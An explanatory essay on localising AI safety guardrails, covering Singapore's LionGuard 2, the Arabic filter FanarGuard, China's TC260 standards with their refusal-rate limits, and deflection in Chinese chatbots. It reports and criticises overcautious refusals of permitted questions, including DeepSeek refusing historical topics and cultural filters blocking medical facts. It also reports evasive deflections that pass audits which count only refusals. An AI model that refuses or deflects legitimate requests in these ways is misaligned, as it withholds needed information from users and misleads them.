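An embedding model from OpenAI converts a message into 3,072 numbers. A small network then returns one score for whether the message is unsafe and others for six kinds of harm. Hateful, sexual and self-harm content have two levels of severity, and the network is designed so that it never gives the severe level a higher probability than the milder one. The network has only 850,000 parameters, and GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes without specialised chips.

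The training set contains 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 forum comments that a language model rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English collections. Six people and six language models labelled a sample, and the three models that agreed most with the people then labelled the full set. The team discarded any text on which those three disagreed. This improved the test results but also removed ambiguous messages, which are often the most important ones for a guardrail to classify correctly.

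The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on RabakBench, a test of local speech.

| Guardrail | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 69.6 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |

A lead of more than 18 points on Singlish is large, but the comparison favours LionGuard 2. LionGuard 2's developers also created RabakBench, and they used a threshold of 0.5 for every system, which may not have suited the others. A better threshold probably wouldn't be enough to fix a score of 7.4 in Tamil.

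An experiment with the training data gives stronger evidence for using local material, because nothing else changed. The average F1 was 80.3 with only Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English data, and 81.5 with both. Adding the English data to the local comments raised the score by about one point.

LionGuard 2 doesn't transfer well to other regions. On the regional benchmark's translated prompts, it scored 72.7 in the Southeast Asian languages, well below Llama Guard 4. This isn't a fault, since it wasn't designed for most of those languages, but a company in Bangkok would need to collect its own data.

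### What translated training data loses

Many developers avoid collecting local data by translating an English collection, but a translation contains only the harms in its source. *LionGuard* (2024), which describes the first version of the local filter, includes a forum comment that uses "CECA" as a slur. CECA is a trade agreement between India and Singapore, and some Singaporeans use its name to insult Indian migrants. OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective and Llama Guard all missed the comment. An English collection from elsewhere, and therefore its translation, is unlikely to contain that insult. The local filter also missed a comment that called Malaysian residents leeches, which OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both caught.

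Translation also usually produces one standard language at a time. The parent's message about the tablets mixes English, Malay and a local particle in nine words. An automatic translator would turn an English version into standard Malay, so the training data would contain nothing like the original.

Translation can also weaken offensive text. Tan and colleagues used a language model to translate their comments into Malay and Tamil, and suspected that it dropped the offensive meaning or misunderstood the context. A version of their classifier trained only on Singlish had an F1 of 50.9 in Tamil on RabakBench. Adding the translations to the training data lowered this to 23.1, even though they included Tamil. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard model for Southeast Asia, adds that translated data often leaves out local food, traditions, history and places.

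FanarGuard seems to be a counterexample, because its developers translated much of its Arabic training data from English. They used Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text. Annotators rated a sample of the translations 4.49 out of 5 on average, although one translation turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The 2-billion-parameter version of FanarGuard averaged an F1 of 0.82 on Arabic safety tests and 0.84 on English ones. WildGuard, an English guard model, averaged 0.57 on the Arabic tests and 0.86 on the English ones. Translation therefore helped a great deal compared with having no Arabic data. But the Arabic tests were also translated from English, so they couldn't show whether FanarGuard misses Arabic slang or local insults.

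*CultureGuard* (2025) adapts an English collection to other cultures, producing 386,661 examples in nine languages. The adapted collection keeps the English list of harms, so it could still miss harms that are not on that list.

### FanarGuard and Arab norms

FanarGuard gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural alignment, so a customer can set a threshold for each. An answer about frog meat could score high on harmlessness and low on cultural alignment.

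To decide which norms to apply, Fatehkia and colleagues first collected answers that users of Fanar, an Arabic chat service, had flagged as out of line with Arab norms. They sorted these answers into themes such as family, gender roles, religion, politics and bodily autonomy. Language models then wrote questions and answers on these themes, and a panel of language models rated them. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a description of the wider system, likewise traces the norms to regional sensitivities and patterns of use. Collecting complaints is a practical way to find out what offends people, but users who are content with an answer seldom report it.

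Three annotators with doctorates in the social sciences, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated 1,448 test answers for cultural alignment. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. They scored about 20% of the answers from two Arabic models below 3, compared with 30–37% of those from general models. Filters trained only on safety data correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.13 and 0.15), while the complete versions of the filters reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.54.

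Fatehkia and colleagues report that FanarGuard agrees with the annotators more closely than the annotators agree with one another. On average, the best version's ratings differed from the annotators' mean by 0.79 points, and each annotator's ratings differed from the mean of the other two by 0.80. That difference is tiny, and the filter had the steadier target, since it was compared with a mean of three ratings instead of two. The intraclass correlation was higher for the annotators (0.64) than for the filter (0.54). FanarGuard is clearly better at this task than a general safety filter, but these results don't show that it is better than a person.

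Another concern is that the language models rating cultural alignment were instructed to give the top rating to answers that uphold family, religious and social values, or to neutral facts outside sensitive areas. A plain factual answer about emergency contraception for an unmarried woman meets neither description. If the medicines assistant blocked every answer with a low cultural score, she might not get the information in time for the contraception to work. The owners could instead use the cultural score to adjust an answer's wording, and withhold medical facts only on the basis of the harm score or the support check.

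### When members of a society disagree

Even three annotators with similar education often disagreed about Arab norms. In a review of 17 answers with especially wide differences in ratings, four concerned debatable topics, such as criticism of religion. Three concerned factual questions that an annotator may have been uncomfortable rating, including one about the regulation of LGBTQ+ matters in Western countries. Four answers contained invented content, one misread the question, and five looked like they had been labelled by mistake. Better instructions might prevent some of these mistakes but wouldn't resolve disagreements about religion.

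The rule for combining annotators' judgments can change which questions count as culturally sensitive. FanarGuard's main text reports that a majority vote decided this, while its appendix reports that one annotator's flag was enough. The second rule gives the most weight to the annotator who is most easily offended.

Majority voting can hide disagreement within a country. Suppose 70% of a country finds a statement offensive. A random panel of three people will label it offensive 78% of the time, and a panel of nine will do so 90% of the time. The larger panel's label is more consistent but less likely to reflect the view of the other 30%. A guard model trained on such labels may treat the statement as plainly offensive.

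The Southeast Asian benchmark at least records such disputes. Four annotators labelled each prompt and answer about local taboos, and those without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive" instead of safe or harmful. For example, people differ on whether criticising the Thai royal family is acceptable. Criticism is legal in Thailand, but insulting the family can have legal consequences. About half the prompts in this set were labelled sensitive. The benchmark's 50 annotators were students at leading universities who had passed an English test, so a sample that included older or less educated people might have disagreed even more.

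The three guard models that the team examined did not reflect this uncertainty and usually scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a grey zone would send few of these items to a person. The owners could instead send all items on those subjects to human review, whatever their score.

Asking a model to imagine another group's opinion doesn't work reliably either. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict how people from different cultural groups had rated 7,119 items. They couldn't do so dependably, even with training. In the Southeast Asian study, an instruction to consider local norms raised the score of a model with extensive regional training by 7.3 points in the regional languages, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. A written policy that only tells a model to "respect local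 culture" is therefore unlikely to help much. The policy should state the norms, and people from the groups concerned should check the results.

### China's standards

China has specified guardrails in unusual detail. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025).

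Both documents list 31 risks. The first group includes incitement to subvert the state, separatism and harm to the national image, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, damage to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. The controls form a stack much like those in earlier sections:

- **Keywords and classifiers** check what users type. The keyword library has at least 200 terms for each of the 8 political and public-order risks and 100 for each of the 9 kinds of discrimination. That accounts for 2,500 of its 10,000 terms.
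- **Test questions** measure the results. One bank of 2,000 checks whether answers contain any listed risk. Two banks of 500 check whether the model refuses forbidden questions and answers permitted ones.
- **Monitoring staff** follow national policy and analyse complaints, in numbers that suit the size of the service.

The figures people most often quote are a minimum of 10,000 keywords, a minimum refusal rate of 95% for forbidden questions, and a maximum refusal rate of 5% for permitted ones. Both documents contain all three, but the figures are not equally binding in each.

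| Provision | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions | Required | Reference appendix |
| Refuse at most 5% of permitted questions | Required | Reference appendix |
| At least 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks | Required | Required |
| Monitoring staff and a complaints channel | Required | Required |
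| Suspending a user | After three violations in a row or five in a day | After a number the company sets and announces |

The Chinese original, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also marks the appendix as informative. The main text requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it sets no rate. Assessors may still use the appendix's numbers, since the standard is partly meant to support the registration and testing of services. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition in China's AI industry.

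The test is fairly small, since an assessor need only draw 300 questions from each bank. A model that refuses 285 of 300 forbidden questions barely passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from 92% to 97%.

The 5% limit on refusing permitted questions is also generous. If 1 question in 1,000 is forbidden, a service that just met both limits would refuse 950 forbidden questions and 49,950 permitted ones out of every million. The real number of wrong refusals should be lower, because the permitted test questions deliberately cover delicate subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history. In principle, this choice of questions also prevents a model from passing by refusing everything about politics.

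Neither the 2024 document nor the main text of the 2025 standard requires a service to hand a distressed user over to a person or to follow a set procedure in a crisis. Services offering medical information or psychological counselling need protections suited to the risk, but companies must decide what those are. A medicines assistant could meet the requirements for keywords, test questions and staff and still have nobody available to talk to a suicidal user.

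### Deflection in Chinese chatbots

A limit on refusals gives companies a reason to avoid a question without refusing it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models with requests that varied in political subject and in how much they could help people organise collective action. Deflections, such as pointing the user to official channels or qualifying the answer until it was little help, made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would miss these deflections, and the standards don't specify how to count them.

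The study also tested how the models classified the requests. The three that complied labelled political criticism with little potential for collective action as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. They therefore seem able to distinguish criticism from organising, which would be hard to do with a keyword library. The results can't show whether a deflection came from the model's training or a separate filter, or whether the standards caused it. Companies may also avoid politics because other laws, or officials, make mistakes risky.

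Overall refusal rates are a poor measure of censorship because they don't show which topics a model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used material from Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025, recorded refusals in 2.5% of DeepSeek's responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the topics DeepSeek refused included the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule in China, which are historical facts that a reader may have no other convenient way to look up.

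### One standard or many

A single global standard would avoid some of these problems, but its writers would have to decide whose norms it follows. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that current methods aim at a "moral median" that reinforces dominant norms and sidelines minorities in the name of universal safety. The study's evidence for this is limited because it used three language models in place of human raters. Still, the Southeast Asian and Arabic results show that guard models trained mainly on English often fail to recognise what other societies object to.

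Adapting guardrails to local norms also harms some people. A government can describe political censorship as respect for local values, and a majority can describe its dislike of a minority the same way. FanarGuard's themes include sexuality, gender identity and the representation of minorities. A gay man in Cairo who asks the medicines assistant about drugs that prevent HIV belongs to Arab society as much as the people who would find his question offensive. If the guardrail follows the local norm and blocks the answer, he is denied medical information to spare other people discomfort.

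One common proposal is a fixed minimum that applies everywhere, with local additions. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for several cultures and languages, supports part of this by rating safety violations separately from cultural inappropriateness. This separation lets a local team adjust the cultural rating without weakening the safety rating. The minimum may also be easier to agree on than the dispute suggests, since the Chinese standards and the instructions for the Southeast Asian annotators both list violence, discrimination or hatred, defamation and breaches of privacy. But two countries can agree on a heading such as "false and harmful information" and apply it to very different statements.

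Local rules also usually add restrictions, so a minimum list of things to block does not limit censorship. There should also be a list of answers that no local rule may remove. China's pair of refusal rates has this two-part form, whether or not one agrees with its choice of forbidden questions. For the medicines assistant, the protected answers could include emergency numbers, maximum doses, dangerous interactions and the facts about any licensed medicine. The owners would then test for wrongly withheld answers in every country and count evasive replies as failures.

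Publishing the policy lets outsiders see what a company blocks and argue about it. China's standards are public, so foreign researchers can criticise their categories, but they don't require companies to publish the keywords. Appeals can correct a guardrail that misclassified Singlish and show a company that a cultural rule is unpopular, particularly if people from the affected group help decide the appeals. They offer little to someone who objects to a legal requirement, because a company can't waive a rule that the state obliges it to enforce. This limit applies in China even though its standards require a complaints channel with time limits.

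If a country's law forbids an answer on the protected list, the owners of the medicines assistant have to choose between withholding the answer and withdrawing the assistant from that country. Withdrawing it would also deprive the parent with the toddler of a poison centre's number. If they stay, and the law allows it, the assistant should tell the user that the law prevents it from answering. If it deflected the question instead, the man in Cairo could conclude that no such medicine exists.
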